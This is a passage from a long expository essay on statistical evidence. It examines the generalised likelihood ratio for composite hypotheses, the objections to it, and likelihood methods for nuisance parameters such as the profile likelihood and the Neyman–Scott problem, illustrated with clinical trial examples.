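In a 2014 working paper, Bickel also relates the generalised likelihood ratio to Bayes factors. The ratio is the factor by which the odds would change for someone who had put all the prior weight within each hypothesis on the member that turned out to fit best. In the drug trial, that person would have been certain beforehand that the success rate was 9/17 if the treatment was better and exactly 0.2 if it wasn't. Nobody would hold such a prior except by luck, so the connection doesn't justify interpreting the trial's ratio of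 91 as if it compared two simple hypotheses.

### Possibility instead of probability

Taking the maximum looks less arbitrary in possibility theory, an alternative to probability theory for representing uncertainty. The probabilities of rival hypotheses add up, but the possibility of "A or B" is the larger of their two possibilities. Applied to height, this rule would make "Jackson or Johnson" as tall as the taller man.

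Didier Dubois, Serafín Moral and Henri Prade connected likelihood with possibility theory in 1997, but the connection is apparently not well known among statisticians, according to *Is profile likelihood a true likelihood?* (2018). The possibility of a hypothesis is the highest likelihood among its members divided by the highest likelihood in the whole model. Patriota proves that this measure satisfies the rules of possibility theory, including coherence. The generalised likelihood ratio between two hypotheses is the ratio of their possibilities.

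In the drug trial, "the rate is above 0.2" has a possibility of 1 and "the rate is at most 0.2" has a possibility of 1/91, or 0.011. But a hypothesis and its negation can both have high possibilities. "The rate is at most 0.6" has a possibility of 1 and "the rate is above 0.6" has a possibility of 0.84, because the data fit rates on both sides of 0.6 almost equally well. So a possibility of 1 means only that the data provide no evidence against the hypothesis, and they may not refute the alternative either.

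Possibility theory shows that the general law belongs to a consistent system, but not that evidence has to follow that system's rules. A related theory, the theory of belief functions developed by Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer, gives different answers. Monney (2013) uses it in *From Likelihood to Plausibility*. He starts from a mechanism that could have produced the data and asks how probable it is that the mechanism's hidden details are compatible with a hypothesis.

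One of his examples is an urn with four balls, numbered 1 to 4, in which the white balls have the lowest numbers and the rest are black. We see the colour of each ball we draw but not its number. If we knew that ball 3 was white, we could infer that at least three balls were white. When every ball drawn is white, the possible inferences are nested ("at least one", "at least two" and so on), and Monney's measure equals the generalised likelihood ratio.

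This agreement does not hold when we draw one white ball and then one black one. The white ball must have had the lower number, which leaves six equally probable pairs of numbers. Five are compatible with "one or three white balls" and four with "two white balls", so Monney's measure favours the uneven urn by 5 to 4. But these draws are less probable from either kind of uneven urn than from the even one, so Zhang's first axiom favours the even urn. Monney also describes another mechanism, under which every colour has the same probability as before but his formulas favour the uneven urn by 1.36 to 1. He acknowledges that the answer depends on the mechanism. The general law needs only the probabilities of the data, which is an advantage when nobody knows the mechanism.

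### Three medical trials

Zhang applies the general law to three trials, comparing each hypothesis with its negation:

| Trial | Hypothesis | Generalised likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 17 patients | Success rate above 0.2 | 91 |
| 164 children with kidney cancer | Response rate for chemotherapy at most 10 points below that for radiation | 138 |
| The same children | Response rate for chemotherapy higher than that for radiation | 1.4 |
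| 25 patients taking a generic and a brand-name drug | Ratio of average absorption between 0.8 and 1.25 | Over 1,000,000 |
| The same 25 patients | Ratio of standard deviations between 0.8 and 1.25 | 1.1 |

In the kidney cancer trial, 83 of 88 children responded to chemotherapy (94.3%) and 69 of 76 responded to radiation (90.8%). These observed rates are the best-supported pair overall, and they satisfy both the hypothesis that chemotherapy is less than 10 points worse than radiation and the hypothesis that it is better. If chemotherapy is at least 10 points worse, even the best-fitting pair of rates makes the data 138 times less probable than the observed rates do. But if chemotherapy is no better than radiation, both rates could be about 92.7%, which fits the data almost as well as the observed rates do. The trial is therefore strong evidence that chemotherapy is less than 10 points worse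 than radiation, but hardly any evidence that it is better.

In the third trial, each patient took both drugs, in random order. It provides overwhelming evidence that on average the body absorbs the same amount of each drug, within the usual limits, but almost no evidence about whether absorption varies equally from patient to patient. Zhang proposed the limits for the standard deviations himself, because regulators have no general standard for them. Both comparisons leave other parameters unspecified, and he sets those to their best-fitting values as well.

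These answers are what most readers of the trials would want, and nobody has to choose which pairs of values to compare.

### The connection with likelihood intervals

The general law gives likelihood intervals a meaning they lack under the original law. In the drug trial, the interval with k = 8 runs from 0.29 to 0.76. The trial supports "between 0.29 and 0.76" over "outside that range" by a factor of exactly 8, because the best-supported values outside the interval have one eighth of the maximum likelihood.

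We can also find the generalised likelihood ratio from the interval. Raising k widens the interval, and the ratio is the value of k at which the interval first touches the edge of the hypothesis. For the hypothesis "the rate is above 0.2", the lower end reaches 0.2 when k is about 91. For any smaller k, the whole interval lies inside the hypothesis.

Zhang proves this for any hypothesis and any number of parameters. The generalised likelihood ratio for a hypothesis over its negation is above 1 exactly when some likelihood interval with k above 1 lies inside the hypothesis, and the ratio equals the largest such k (strictly, the limit of such values). This holds because an interval lies inside the hypothesis as long as every value outside the hypothesis has a likelihood below 1/k of the maximum. With several parameters, the interval becomes a region.

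Researchers had already used intervals in this way. Zhang reports that in 2008 Choi, Caffo and Rohde proposed that a generic drug trial supports equivalence if a likelihood interval lies inside the equivalence limits, and that a larger k means stronger evidence. Bickel recalls that Fisher, much earlier, called parameter values "obviously open to grave suspicion" if their likelihood was less than a fifteenth of the maximum.

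Someone who reports a ratio of 91 is describing the same graph that Blume would publish. To adopt the general law, Blume would therefore need to accept only one more claim, that this ratio measures the evidence for one composite hypothesis over another.

### The same statistic as a familiar test

Frequentists have long used the generalised likelihood ratio in the likelihood ratio test, which divides the highest likelihood anywhere in the model by the highest likelihood in the null hypothesis. The result equals the generalised likelihood ratio for the alternative over the null when that ratio is above 1, and equals 1 otherwise. For the drug trial, with "no better" as the null hypothesis, this result is 91.

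In a test, the researcher compares the maximised ratio with a critical value, which depends on the problem as well as on the permitted error rate. In large samples, a 5% test usually rejects a null hypothesis that fixes one parameter when the ratio is above 6.8, but if the null hypothesis fixes five parameters, the ratio has to be above about 250. Under the general law, a ratio of 100 represents the same strength of evidence in both problems. A frequentist would object that an alternative with five free parameters can fit a lot of noise, and *Measuring support for a hypothesis about a random parameter* (2011) also warns that the maximised ratio tends to overfit.

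Zhang uses the shared statistic to translate published test results when the raw data are unavailable. For a one-sided test about the mean of normal measurements with known variance, a p-value below 0.5 corresponds to a ratio of

exp(z²/2),

where z is the number of standard errors between the average and the null value. A p-value of 0.05 then corresponds to a ratio of only 3.9, and one of 0.025 to 6.8.

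If a paper states only that the result was significant at the 5% level, the ratio is 20. The alternative includes effects so large that a significant result is practically certain, while the probability of significance under the null hypothesis is at most 5%, and 1/0.05 is 20. The ratio is much higher than 3.9 because "significant" covers a p-value of one in a million as well as one of 0.049. A result that isn't significant gives a ratio of 0.95, which is almost no evidence for the null hypothesis. Zhang would rather apply the general law to the original data, because reporting only significance can change the ratio from 3.9 to 20.

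### What happens with more data

With enough data, the general law favours the true hypothesis unless the truth lies on the boundary between the two. Zhang proves this under technical conditions that common models satisfy. If the true success rate is 0.5, the generalised likelihood ratio for "better" grows without limit, because the data increasingly favour 0.5 over even the best-supported rate up to 0.2. If the true rate is 0.1, the ratio shrinks towards zero. If the model is wrong, its closest approximation to the truth takes the place of the truth, as with simple hypotheses.

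Bickel obtains a similar result for the hypothesis that a parameter lies inside a given interval. He also finds that misleading evidence becomes much rarer, even in small samples, when researchers replace a simple hypothesis with an interval.

More data don't help if the true rate is exactly 0.2, the boundary between the two hypotheses. "No better" is then true, but rates just above 0.2 fit almost as well, and in large trials the ratio favours each hypothesis about half the time. By Zhang's formula for this case, the probability of a ratio of 8 or more for "better" stays at about 2%, and that of a ratio of 32 or more at about 0.4%, however many patients take part. This matters little when nobody expects the boundary value to be exactly right. It matters more when the null hypothesis consists of one point, because the whole hypothesis then lies on the boundary.

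### Later use in clinical trials

Zhang and B. Zhang presented the general law to medical statisticians in 2013 in "A Likelihood Paradigm for Clinical Trials". In a published comment, *Pseudo-Likelihood, Explanatory Power, and Bayes's Theorem* (2013), Bickel praised their examples as a compelling case that medicine needs to measure evidence for composite hypotheses. Blume, in another comment, saw no such need.

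In 2023, *A Likelihood Perspective on Dose-Finding Study Designs in Oncology* reported that the generalised likelihood ratio agrees with common practice in late-stage trials, where researchers usually expect a ratio of at least 6.82. This agreement supports the general law less than it seems to, because a one-sided p-value of 0.025 corresponds to a ratio of about 6.8 in the simplest trials, which makes the two thresholds equivalent there.

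The 2023 article applies the ratio to early cancer trials, where the usual standards are much less settled. Doctors give a drug to a few patients at a time and look for the highest dose at which severe side effects occur at no more than a target rate, such as 25%. After each group, they judge whether the true rate at the current dose is above the target, which means comparing two composite hypotheses. Zhang's rule is to raise the dose if the ratio for "at or below the target" reaches a chosen cutoff, lower it if the ratio for "above the target" reaches another cutoff, and otherwise treat more patients at the same dose.

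If x of n patients have severe side effects and this share, p, is below the target t, the ratio in favour of "at or below the target" is

(p/t)ˣ × ((1 − p)/(1 − t))ⁿ⁻ˣ.

Groups this small can't provide much evidence that a dose is safe. If none of six patients has severe side effects and the target is 30%, the likelihood ratio is 8.5, which is barely moderate evidence. If one of the six has them, the ratio is between 1.02 and 1.33 for targets from 20% to 30%.

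Zhang then calculates how much evidence several widely used designs implicitly require before they change the dose. All the cutoffs are below 2, and most are below 1.5. Low cutoffs may be unavoidable in such small trials, but two of the designs require much more evidence to lower the dose than to raise it. That is hard to justify, because an excessive dose can seriously harm patients. Zhang reports that designs with a higher cutoff for raising the dose than for lowering it expose fewer patients to excessive doses and find the right dose about as accurately.

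The same approach can use data from lower doses. Suppose severe side effects occur in none of three patients at the first dose, one of six at the second and none of three at the third. The target is 25%. The data from the third dose alone give a ratio of 2.37 in favour of "at or below the target". If we assume that a higher dose is never safer than a lower one, the patient who had severe side effects at the second dose also counts against the third, and the ratio drops to 1.53.

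## What are the objections to judging by the best-supported member?

Royall raised one objection before anyone had proposed the general law. He distinguished logical evidence from statistical evidence and warned against substituting one for the other. A vaguer claim about the urn is logically safer, whatever the draws show. Zhang's second axiom, by which support for a hypothesis extends to whatever it entails, seems to make this substitution.

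Zhang answers that a hypothesis never gains support under the general law merely by being vaguer. The data support "1/4 or 3/4" over "1/4" only if a share of 3/4 has a higher likelihood than 1/4. The same holds for other rivals. Five draws without a white ball support "uneven" over "even" because a share of 1/4 fits them better than 1/2 does. If we instead draw one white ball and one red, neither uneven share fits better than 1/2, so the data no longer support "uneven" over "even", although the logical relations between the hypotheses are the same.

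This answers the objection as Royall stated it, but the axiom has another problem. Zhang finds it hard to imagine data that support a hypothesis over something it entails. Fitelson's card example provides such data, at least if support is measured by the factor by which a probability rises. Learning that a card is a spade quadruples the probability that it is the ace of spades but only doubles the probability that it is black. A hypothesis can never be more probable than one it entails, but its probability can rise by a larger factor. Under the general law, the two hypotheses tie because the best-supported black cards are spades.

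Bickel treats coherence as a minimal requirement for judging whether there is enough evidence to accept a hypothesis. The law of likelihood was instead supposed to measure what the data contribute, and it isn't obvious that such a measure must also be coherent.

### Support that any result would provide

The trick deck illustrates an objection to the axiom. Likelihoodists could accept the ratio of 52 because it supported only one particular kind of trick deck. They can't give that answer under the general law, because the ace of diamonds, like every other card, supports "this is a trick deck" over "this is a normal deck" by 52 to 1. If the deck is normal, any draw is therefore certain to produce strong evidence against that, even for someone whose odds would stay the same whatever card was drawn.

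In the trial of 17 patients, too, the general law says that the results support "every patient's result was predetermined" over a success rate of 0.5, by 131,072 to 1. Any other sequence of results would have given the same ratio.

*A Likelihood Perspective on Dose-Finding Study Designs in Oncology* concedes that both the original and the general law are of questionable value in some "pathological examples". Zhang defends the measure there by saying that it works well in real clinical trials. That is a fair reason to use it for one or two success rates, but it doesn't support the general law as an account of what evidence is, because the axioms make no exception for hypotheses that could fit anything.

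The three-urn example shows a milder version of the same conflict, where the generalised likelihood ratio for "uneven" is 7.6 even when the stockroom's contents mean that the draws lower the odds on "uneven". When the rival is a simple hypothesis, the ratio is the largest factor by which the data could raise anyone's odds on the composite hypothesis, however that person divides the weight within it. In the drug trial, nobody's odds on "the rate is above 0.2" against "the rate is exactly 0.2" should rise by a factor of more than 91. So a low ratio shows that the data can't be strong evidence for the composite, but a high ratio doesn't show that they are. When both hypotheses are composite, the ratio isn't an upper limit. Someone who took "better" to mean a rate of 0.5 and "no better" to mean 0.1 should raise their odds on "better" by a factor of about 17,700.

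Zhang replies that if the answer varies with the prior, this only highlights how subjective the Bayesian approach is, and doesn't rule out interpreting evidence about composite hypotheses objectively. That is true, but the ratio's effect on the odds was the best reason for using it to measure strength. Without that effect, the general law needs some other reason to treat a ratio of 91 between composite hypotheses as equal to a ratio of 91 between simple ones, and Zhang's axioms don't provide one.

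### Exact hypotheses can't win

Suppose that a million tosses of a coin give exactly 500,000 heads. This seems to support "the coin is fair" over "the coin is not fair". But under the general law the ratio is only 1, because "not fair" includes chances of heads as close to 0.5 as we like, just as "some other rate" included rates next to 9/17 in the drug trial. Any other number of heads gives a ratio in favour of "not fair". Likewise, in any smooth model, the hypothesis that a parameter has an exact value can at best tie with the hypothesis that it doesn't.

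When a fair coin is tossed many times, half of all experiments favour "not fair" by a factor of at least about 1.26, and adding more tosses doesn't lower that factor. Zhang shows that if readers know only that a published two-sided test of an exact value was not significant, the likelihood ratio is typically 1, which favours neither hypothesis.

One defense of this result is that no experiment can distinguish a chance of 0.5 from one of 0.5000001, so perhaps no data should support 0.5 over everything else. But scientists often take exact hypotheses seriously, for instance that a gene has nothing to do with a disease, and want to be able to find evidence for them.

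Bickel's main remedy is to replace the exact value with an interval. For example, "the chance of heads is exactly 0.5" becomes "the chance of heads is between 0.45 and 0.55". If 1,000 tosses give 500 heads, the best-supported values outside the interval are its ends, and the ratio in favour of the interval is about 152. If the coin is fair, the probability that 1,000 tosses misleadingly favour "not exactly 0.5" by a ratio of 8 or more is about 4%, but the probability that they favour "outside 0.45 to 0.55" by that much is less than one in a million.

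The drawback is that someone has to choose the interval. With an interval of 0.49 to 0.51, the same 500 heads give a ratio of only 1.2. Regulators have already set the limits for trials of generic drugs, but nobody has set them for studies of thousands of genes. For those studies, Bickel suggests making the hypotheses imprecise so that the result is less sensitive to the choice.

In his 2014 working paper, Bickel grants that scientists still need to compare exact null hypotheses with composite alternatives, and he proposes another remedy, model fusion. His data are differences in SAT scores between students who took a training programme and those who didn't, at eight exam sites. Under the plain general law, the data inevitably favoured "the programme had an effect" at all eight sites.

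Bickel then added a cruder model in which the standardised effect at each site is either 0 or 2. He used it to rate how well the data fit each possible number of sites with no effect. For each number, he multiplied that rating by the support for the hypothesis in the original model, given that number, and kept the largest product. An exact hypothesis can now be the better supported one, because the support at each site depends on the data from the others. If exactly six of the eight sites have no effect, the six with the smallest differences are the best candidates. With the two models combined, the evidence favoured "no effect" at most sites. But this result depends on the choice of the second model, including the value of 2.

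### Ratios from separate studies don't multiply

Multiplying the likelihood ratios from independent studies gives the correct combined ratio for two simple hypotheses, but not always for composite ones. Chalom and Prado consider this the general law's greatest problem.

Suppose two measurements from a normal distribution with variance 1 are +2 and −2, and the hypotheses are "the mean is 0" and "the mean is something else". For the first measurement, the best-supported mean is 2, and its likelihood ratio against a mean of 0 is exp(2²/2), or about 7.4. For the second, the best-supported mean is −2, and the ratio is the same. Multiplying the two ratios gives about 55, which would be strong evidence that the mean is not 0. But the two measurements average 0, so the best-supported mean for the pooled data is 0 and the ratio is 1.

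The product is wrong because it takes "something else" to be a mean of 2 for one measurement and −2 for the other, and the mean can't be both. Multiplying works if the same rival is used for both measurements. With a rival mean of 2, the measurement of +2 favours 2 over 0 by 7.4, the measurement of −2 favours 0 over 2 by about 403, and together they favour 0 by about 55.

The same problem can arise in the drug trial. Suppose its 17 patients came from two hospitals, with seven successes in eight patients at the first and two in nine at the second. The ratio for "above 0.2" over "at most 0.2" is about 4,790 at the first hospital and 1.01 at the second, and the product is about 4,860. For all 17 patients together, the ratio is 91. The product would be correct if each hospital could have its own success rate, with both rates above 0.2 under one hypothesis and both at most 0.2 under the other.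 The ratio of 91 is based on the assumption that the hospitals share one rate.

A likelihoodist has a good reply, which is to multiply the studies' likelihood functions first, and only then find the best-supported value in each hypothesis and take the ratio. This always gives the same answer as pooling the data. But it requires each study's likelihood function or raw data to be published, so a generalised likelihood ratio by itself is of little use for combining the evidence later.

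### Misleading evidence with many parameters

The 1/k bound on misleading evidence also no longer holds under the general law, because the law represents a false hypothesis by whichever member best fits the data, including the noise.

Suppose that the null hypothesis fixes d parameters at exactly their true values and the alternative leaves all of them free. Zhang's large-sample theory implies that the probability of a ratio of at least k in favour of the alternative is approximately

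P(χ²_d ≥ 2 ln k),

where χ²_d is the sum of the squares of d independent standard normal variables. For the usual benchmarks, this gives:

| Parameters that the null hypothesis fixes | Probability of a misleading ratio of 8 or more | Probability of a misleading ratio of 32 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 24% | 7% |
| 5 | 53% | 23% |
| 10 | 94% | 73% |

With one parameter, the probability of misleading evidence is well below 1/k, and with two it equals 1/k. With more than two it exceeds 1/k, so the guarantee fails. With ten, the ratio in favour of the false alternative is above 100 half the time.

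These numbers come from Bickel's formulas for several independent hypotheses. The ratio for "the programme had an effect at one or more of the eight sites" over "it had no effect anywhere" is the product of the ratios for the eight sites. Each of those is at least 1 whether or not the programme works, so adding a site can never lower the product.

The number of parameters in the model does not itself matter here, at least when it is small compared with the amount of data. A geometric form of Zhang's theorem shows this for cases where the true value lies on the boundary between hypotheses A and B. In large samples, we can treat the data as a random point that differs from the truth by a standard normal error in each direction. Twice the logarithm of the ratio for A over B is then the squared distance from that point to B minus its squared distance to A.

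If B is a single point and A is everything else, the distance to A is zero and the squared distance to B has one term for each parameter. That gives the table above. If the hypotheses are "above 0.2" and "at most 0.2" and the true rate is exactly 0.2, each hypothesis covers half of a line. The ratio for "above 0.2" then behaves like

exp(Z²/2) if Z is positive, and exp(−Z²/2) if Z is negative,

where Z is a standard normal variable. Only one direction counts, which is why the probability of a misleading ratio of 8 was only about 2% in this case. It stays there even if the model has other parameters that both hypotheses leave free. The one-sided questions in Zhang's own trials are therefore fairly safe. The danger is in comparisons where the null hypothesis fixes many values at once.

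A likelihoodist can answer that error rates are not evidence. Zhang argues similarly when he objects that p-values depend on features of the problem that are "irrelevant from an evidential point of view". But likelihoodists have used the 1/k bound to reassure people who worry about being misled, and they can't rely on it here. The likelihood region with k = 8 has the same weakness, since with ten parameters it contains the true values only about 6% of the time.

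Several statisticians have concluded that the ratio needs calibration, meaning a cutoff that depends on the problem. Bickel cites Korn and Freidlin, who used clinical examples in 2006 to argue that likelihood ratios can mislead in multiple comparisons unless researchers add adjusted p-values or well-supported priors. Strug and Hodge replied in the same year that researchers should deal with error rates when they plan a study, not when they interpret it. Planning can help by enlarging the sample or limiting the number of comparisons, but it can't change the percentages in the table, which already assume a large sample. Another response is to penalise flexible hypotheses, which means giving up the plain maximum.

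### Why the maximum?

Blume worried that nothing singles out one way of turning many likelihoods into one number. Zhang's argument against using the lowest likelihood still leaves several options, but he points out that likelihoodists already face the same choice when a model contains parameters they aren't interested in. Royall and Blume both accept the usual solution of setting those parameters to their best-fitting values, which means taking a maximum over a composite hypothesis. So Blume can't reject the general law simply because other methods exist, although he could still say that the maximum is a convenient approximation for one purpose but a poor measure for another.

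Monney's measure is one rival that also agrees with the original law about simple hypotheses. Chalom and Prado discuss another approach, which Fitelson calls the weak law of likelihood. Under this law, evidence favours A over B if the evidence is more probable when A is true than when B is true, and no more probable when A is false than when B is false. In Fitelson's spade example, the weak law does not settle whether the evidence favours "ace of spades" or "black", so it avoids the original law's awkward answer.

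Chalom and Prado suggest that the weak law could support a theory of evidence for composite hypotheses without priors. This seems too hopeful, because the probability of nine successes in 17 "if the rate is not 0.2" depends on how we weight all the other rates. The problem of composite hypotheses therefore arises even when A and B are both simple.

Bickel's answer to Blume is the most ambitious. He offers a proof that the generalised likelihood ratio is the only measure that is both coherent and equal to the change in the odds for some prior. The idea is easy to see when the rival is simple. Coherence requires the composite to receive at least as much support as its best member. The change in the odds is a weighted average of the members' likelihood ratios, so it can't exceed the largest of them, and only that maximum satisfies both conditions.

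The weak point is the phrase "for some prior". Bickel allows a different prior for each hypothesis, and the prior also has to change with the data, because it puts all its weight on whichever member fits best. For the uneven urn, that means a prior entirely on a white share of 1/4 after five draws without a white ball, but entirely on 3/4 after five white balls, and nobody can hold both. For a person with one fixed prior, the change in the odds is a Bayes factor, which is usually not coherent. Bickel's result therefore narrows the choice for people who want both properties, but gives others little reason to want both.

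### The 2026 comparison and optional stopping

Chugg and colleagues assess the generalised likelihood ratio against 21 criteria that statisticians and philosophers have proposed for measures of evidence. They compare it with p-values, Bayes factors, simple likelihood ratios and e-values, and they favour e-values.

They call the generalised ratio coherent, which they don't say of p-values or Bayes factors. Two analysts with the same data, model and hypotheses must get the same number, because there is no prior to choose. The number doesn't depend on how one expresses the parameter, and it satisfies the likelihood principle. They give the ratio partial credit for favouring the true hypothesis as data accumulate, because it does so only under certain conditions. It also gets partial credit for error rates, because researchers can work these out separately for a given design. It fails their criteria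 for combining evidence across studies.

Their harshest criticism concerns optional stopping, where a researcher looks at the data before deciding whether to stop collecting more. The generalised ratio doesn't depend on the stopping rule, so it formally meets the requirement that the rule should make no difference. But they see "no clear justification at all" for using it here. It doesn't limit the probability of being misled. A Bayes factor may not either, but it still has a clear meaning if the priors reflect trustworthy knowledge.

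This criticism is hard to answer. Armitage's persistent researcher is certain to reach a ratio of 8 against a true mean of zero, but under the original law that ratio favours only one particular mean, which the researcher picked after seeing the data. Under the general law, the ratio counts as evidence for "the mean is not zero", a hypothesis the researcher may have named before taking any measurements. The same is true of a ratio of 32 or higher, although reaching it could take an extremely long time. Savage's answer to Armitage doesn't help, because it covered only simple hypotheses.

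## What can be done when the hypothesis leaves other parameters open?

"The new treatment beats the old one" is composite because it covers a range of success rates. A hypothesis can also be composite when it states an exact value for the quantity we're asking about. For example, "the mean is 5" doesn't determine the probability density of a set of normally distributed measurements unless we also know their variance.

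Suppose five readings are 5, 6, 6, 6 and 7, and we want to compare a true mean of 6 with a true mean of 5. If the standard deviation of a reading is 1, the likelihood ratio for 6 over 5 is exp(5/2), or about 12. With a standard deviation of 2 the ratio is 1.9, and with 0.5 it is about 22,000. If the standard deviation can differ between the hypotheses, the readings can even favour a mean of 5. For example, a mean of 5 with a standard deviation of 1 is favoured over a mean of 6 with a standard deviation of 10 by about 3,000 to 1.

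The standard deviation is a nuisance parameter here, an unknown quantity in the model that the question is not about. Nearly every applied analysis has at least one. Breheny (2025) points out in *Likelihood theory* that even researchers who care about every parameter usually have to think about them one at a time, which makes the others nuisance parameters. Collecting more data doesn't end the problem, because people use the extra data to fit more complex models.

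According to *Is profile likelihood a true likelihood?*, Royall and other likelihoodists generally accept that they lack a systematic method for handling nuisance parameters, and recommend the profile likelihood as the most general of several ad hoc methods. Evans (2026), in *Theory of Statistical Inference*, still lists them as a significant problem for Royall's approach.

### Using only part of the data

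Sometimes one part of the data has a probability that depends only on the parameter of interest. The law then applies to that part without change.

*Elucidating the Foundations of Statistical Inference with 2 x 2 Tables* works through a small trial in which one of ten patients improves on treatment 1 and five of ten improve on treatment 2. The parameter of interest is the odds ratio ω, the odds of improvement on treatment 1 divided by the odds on treatment 2. The hypothesis that the treatments are equally good, ω = 1, is composite because both improvement rates could be 10% or both could be 60%.

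To remove the second unknown, take it as given that six of the 20 patients improved, and ask only how those six divide between the treatments. The probability that exactly one of them was on treatment 1 is

84ω / (7 + 84ω + 315ω² + 480ω³ + 315ω⁴ + 84ω⁵ + 7ω⁶).

Each term in the denominator represents one possible split, from none of the six on treatment 1 to all of them. The coefficients are proportional to the number of ways each split can occur. The overall success rate cancels out, so every value of ω gives the observed split a definite probability. Statisticians call this probability, as a function of ω, a conditional likelihood. It peaks at an odds ratio of about 0.125, where it is 6.89 times as high as at an odds ratio of 1, so the trial is moderate evidence that treatment 2 is better.

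We thereby ignore any information about ω in the total of six, but there is very little. Suppose we knew only that four of the 20 patients had improved. The observed odds ratio could then be 0, 7/27, 1, 27/7 or infinite, and these possibilities favour the two treatments symmetrically. If the groups differ in size, the total can provide weak evidence about which treatment is better, but that evidence is sometimes misleading.

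Fixing the total hardly changes the likelihood function, but p-values are much more sensitive to it. For this trial, Fisher's exact test, which takes the total as given, gives a p-value of 0.14, while Pearson's chi-squared test, which doesn't, gives 0.05. Fixing the total cuts the number of possible results from 121 to seven, so the p-value can take only a few values.

A marginal likelihood removes a nuisance parameter in a similar way. It uses a summary of the data whose distribution doesn't depend on that parameter. For the variance σ² of the five readings, a suitable summary is S, the sum of the squared deviations from their average, which is 2. Its distribution depends on σ² but not on the true mean, and it gives the likelihood

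σ⁻⁴ exp(−S/(2σ²)),

which peaks at S/4, or 0.5.

Conditional and marginal likelihoods are genuine likelihoods because they are probabilities or densities of something we observed. The 1/k bound on misleading evidence therefore holds for any two values of the parameter chosen in advance.

Many questions have no such solution. In the kidney cancer trial, the question was whether the response rate for chemotherapy was less than 10 percentage points below the rate for radiation. Fixing the total number of responses leaves a likelihood for the odds ratio, but the odds ratio doesn't determine the difference between the rates. A 10-point difference corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.5 when the rates are 45% and 55%, but about 3.4 when they are 85% and 95%.

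### The profile likelihood

The profile likelihood is available for almost any question. For each value of the parameter of interest, it sets the nuisance parameters to their best-fitting values. For a mean μ and an unknown standard deviation σ,

L_p(μ) = the maximum of L(μ, σ) over all σ.

For n normally distributed readings, the profile likelihood of μ is proportional to the sum of squared deviations from μ, raised to the power −n/2. In the example, the sum is 2 for a mean of 6 and 7 for a mean of 5, so the profile likelihood is (7/2)^(5/2), or about 23, times as high at 6 as at 5. Each mean is paired with a different variance, 0.4 for a mean of 6 and 1.4 for a mean of 5. Zhang's general law compares two values of μ in the same way.

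Evans objects in *The Concept of Statistical Evidence* that a profile likelihood is in general not a likelihood, because it need not be proportional to the probability of any observation. Evans also shows that it can produce strange results. Suppose ten readings come from a normal distribution with a mean of zero, and their squares add up to 10. The likelihood for the variance peaks at 1. If we also treat ten future readings as unknowns and set them to their best-fitting values, which are all zero, the profile likelihood for the variance peaks at 10/20, or 0.5, although nobody has collected more data. With 1,000 future readings, it would peak at about 0.01.

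A likelihoodist can correctly reply that future readings are not parameters. The model already specifies their probabilities, so we should average over them, which gives back the original likelihood. But a likelihoodist can't do the same with a real nuisance parameter, because they have no probabilities for its values.

*Is profile likelihood a true likelihood?* defends profile likelihood by arguing that it plays the same role in possibility theory as marginal probability does in probability theory. Suppose a crime has three suspects with plausibilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The first wore a red hat and the other two wore blue. If these numbers are probabilities, the culprit's hat was probably blue, because 0.3 + 0.3 is more than 0.4. If they are possibilities, red is the better answer, because the most plausible suspect wore red. The paper still leaves open whether a profile likelihood measures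 evidence, and suggests that the answer may require assumptions about causes.

### Royall's large-sample result

Likelihoodists have a more practical reason to trust profiles. Royall showed in 2000 that profiles have the same large-sample limit on the probability of misleading evidence as ordinary likelihoods, about 2.1% for k = 8 and 0.4% for k = 32 (reported in Baskurt and Strug, 2016, *A composite likelihood ratio approach to the analysis of correlated binary data*). Not knowing the nuisance parameters usually makes the estimate less precise, so it takes more data to separate two given values, but the worst case, measured in standard errors, stays the same. With enough data, the profile also favours the true value over any given false one by as large a factor as one likes.

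These results hold only if the observations are independent draws from one distribution, the model is smooth and correct, and the number of parameters stays fixed as the data accumulate. The limit applies to a false value chosen in advance, not to whichever value fits best.

In small samples, the probability can exceed the large-sample limit. With two normal readings and an unknown variance, it reaches 4.6% for k = 8, when the false mean is about 0.9 standard deviations from the true mean. That is more than twice the limit, though well below 12.5%.

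### The Neyman–Scott problem

Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott showed in 1948 that the condition about the number of parameters matters a great deal. Suppose a laboratory measures each of n blood samples twice to learn the variance σ² of its instrument's errors, which are normal and have the same variance for every sample. Each sample has its own true value, so every new sample adds two readings and one more nuisance parameter.

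The best-fitting value for each sample is the average of its two readings. If the readings differ by d, their squared deviations from that average add up to d²/2. Let S be the total of these sums over all n pairs. The profile likelihood is then proportional to

σ⁻²ⁿ exp(−S/(2σ²)),

which peaks at S/(2n). But the difference between two readings has variance 2σ², so d²/2 is σ² on average, and S is nσ² on average. The profile therefore peaks near half the true variance, and more pairs only make it settle there more firmly. This happens because the average of two readings is always at least as close to them as the sample's true value is, in total squared distance, so the errors look smaller than they are.

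To see how strongly the profile favours the wrong value, call the true variance v. The profile ratio for v/2 over v is 2ⁿ exp(−S/(2v)). If S equals its average, nv, this is

exp(n(ln 2 − 1/2)), or about exp(0.193n).

After 20 pairs the ratio in favor of half the true variance is about 48, which is strong evidence by the usual benchmarks, and after 100 pairs it is about 240 million. The probability of a misleading ratio of 8 or more is 74% with 20 pairs and approaches 100% as the number of pairs grows.

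The differences within pairs avoid the problem because their distribution doesn't depend on the samples' true values. Their likelihood is proportional to

σ⁻ⁿ exp(−S/(2σ²)),

which peaks at S/n, close to the true variance. When S equals its average, the ratio for the true variance over half of it is exp(n(1 − ln 2)/2), or about exp(0.153n). That is about 22 after 20 pairs. The probability that 20 differences favour half the true variance by a factor of 8 or more is only 2.7%.

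Both formulas use the same S and differ only in the power of σ. The profile treats the data as 2n independent pieces of information about the variance, although estimating the n true values has used up half of them. The same thing happens with the five readings, where the profile for the variance peaks at 0.4 and the marginal likelihood at 0.5. The discrepancy disappears as readings accumulate in a single series with one mean, but in the laboratory example it persists however many readings are taken.

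Taking more readings of each blood sample reduces the error but doesn't remove it. With ten readings per sample, the profile peaks near 90% of the true variance. It would typically favour that value over the true variance by a factor of 8 after about 78 samples, compared with 11 in the original problem.

*Revisiting the Neyman-Scott model* (2013) blames the model instead of the method. With two readings per sample, the estimate of each true value never becomes precise, however many samples there are. It argues that statisticians can't dismiss those values as a side issue, because σ² is by definition the variation around them. It calls the model ill-defined and advises scepticism towards any method that appears to work there. This goes too far, because duplicate measurements are an ordinary way to check an instrument, and the differences between paired readings have a well-defined distribution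 with σ² as its only parameter.

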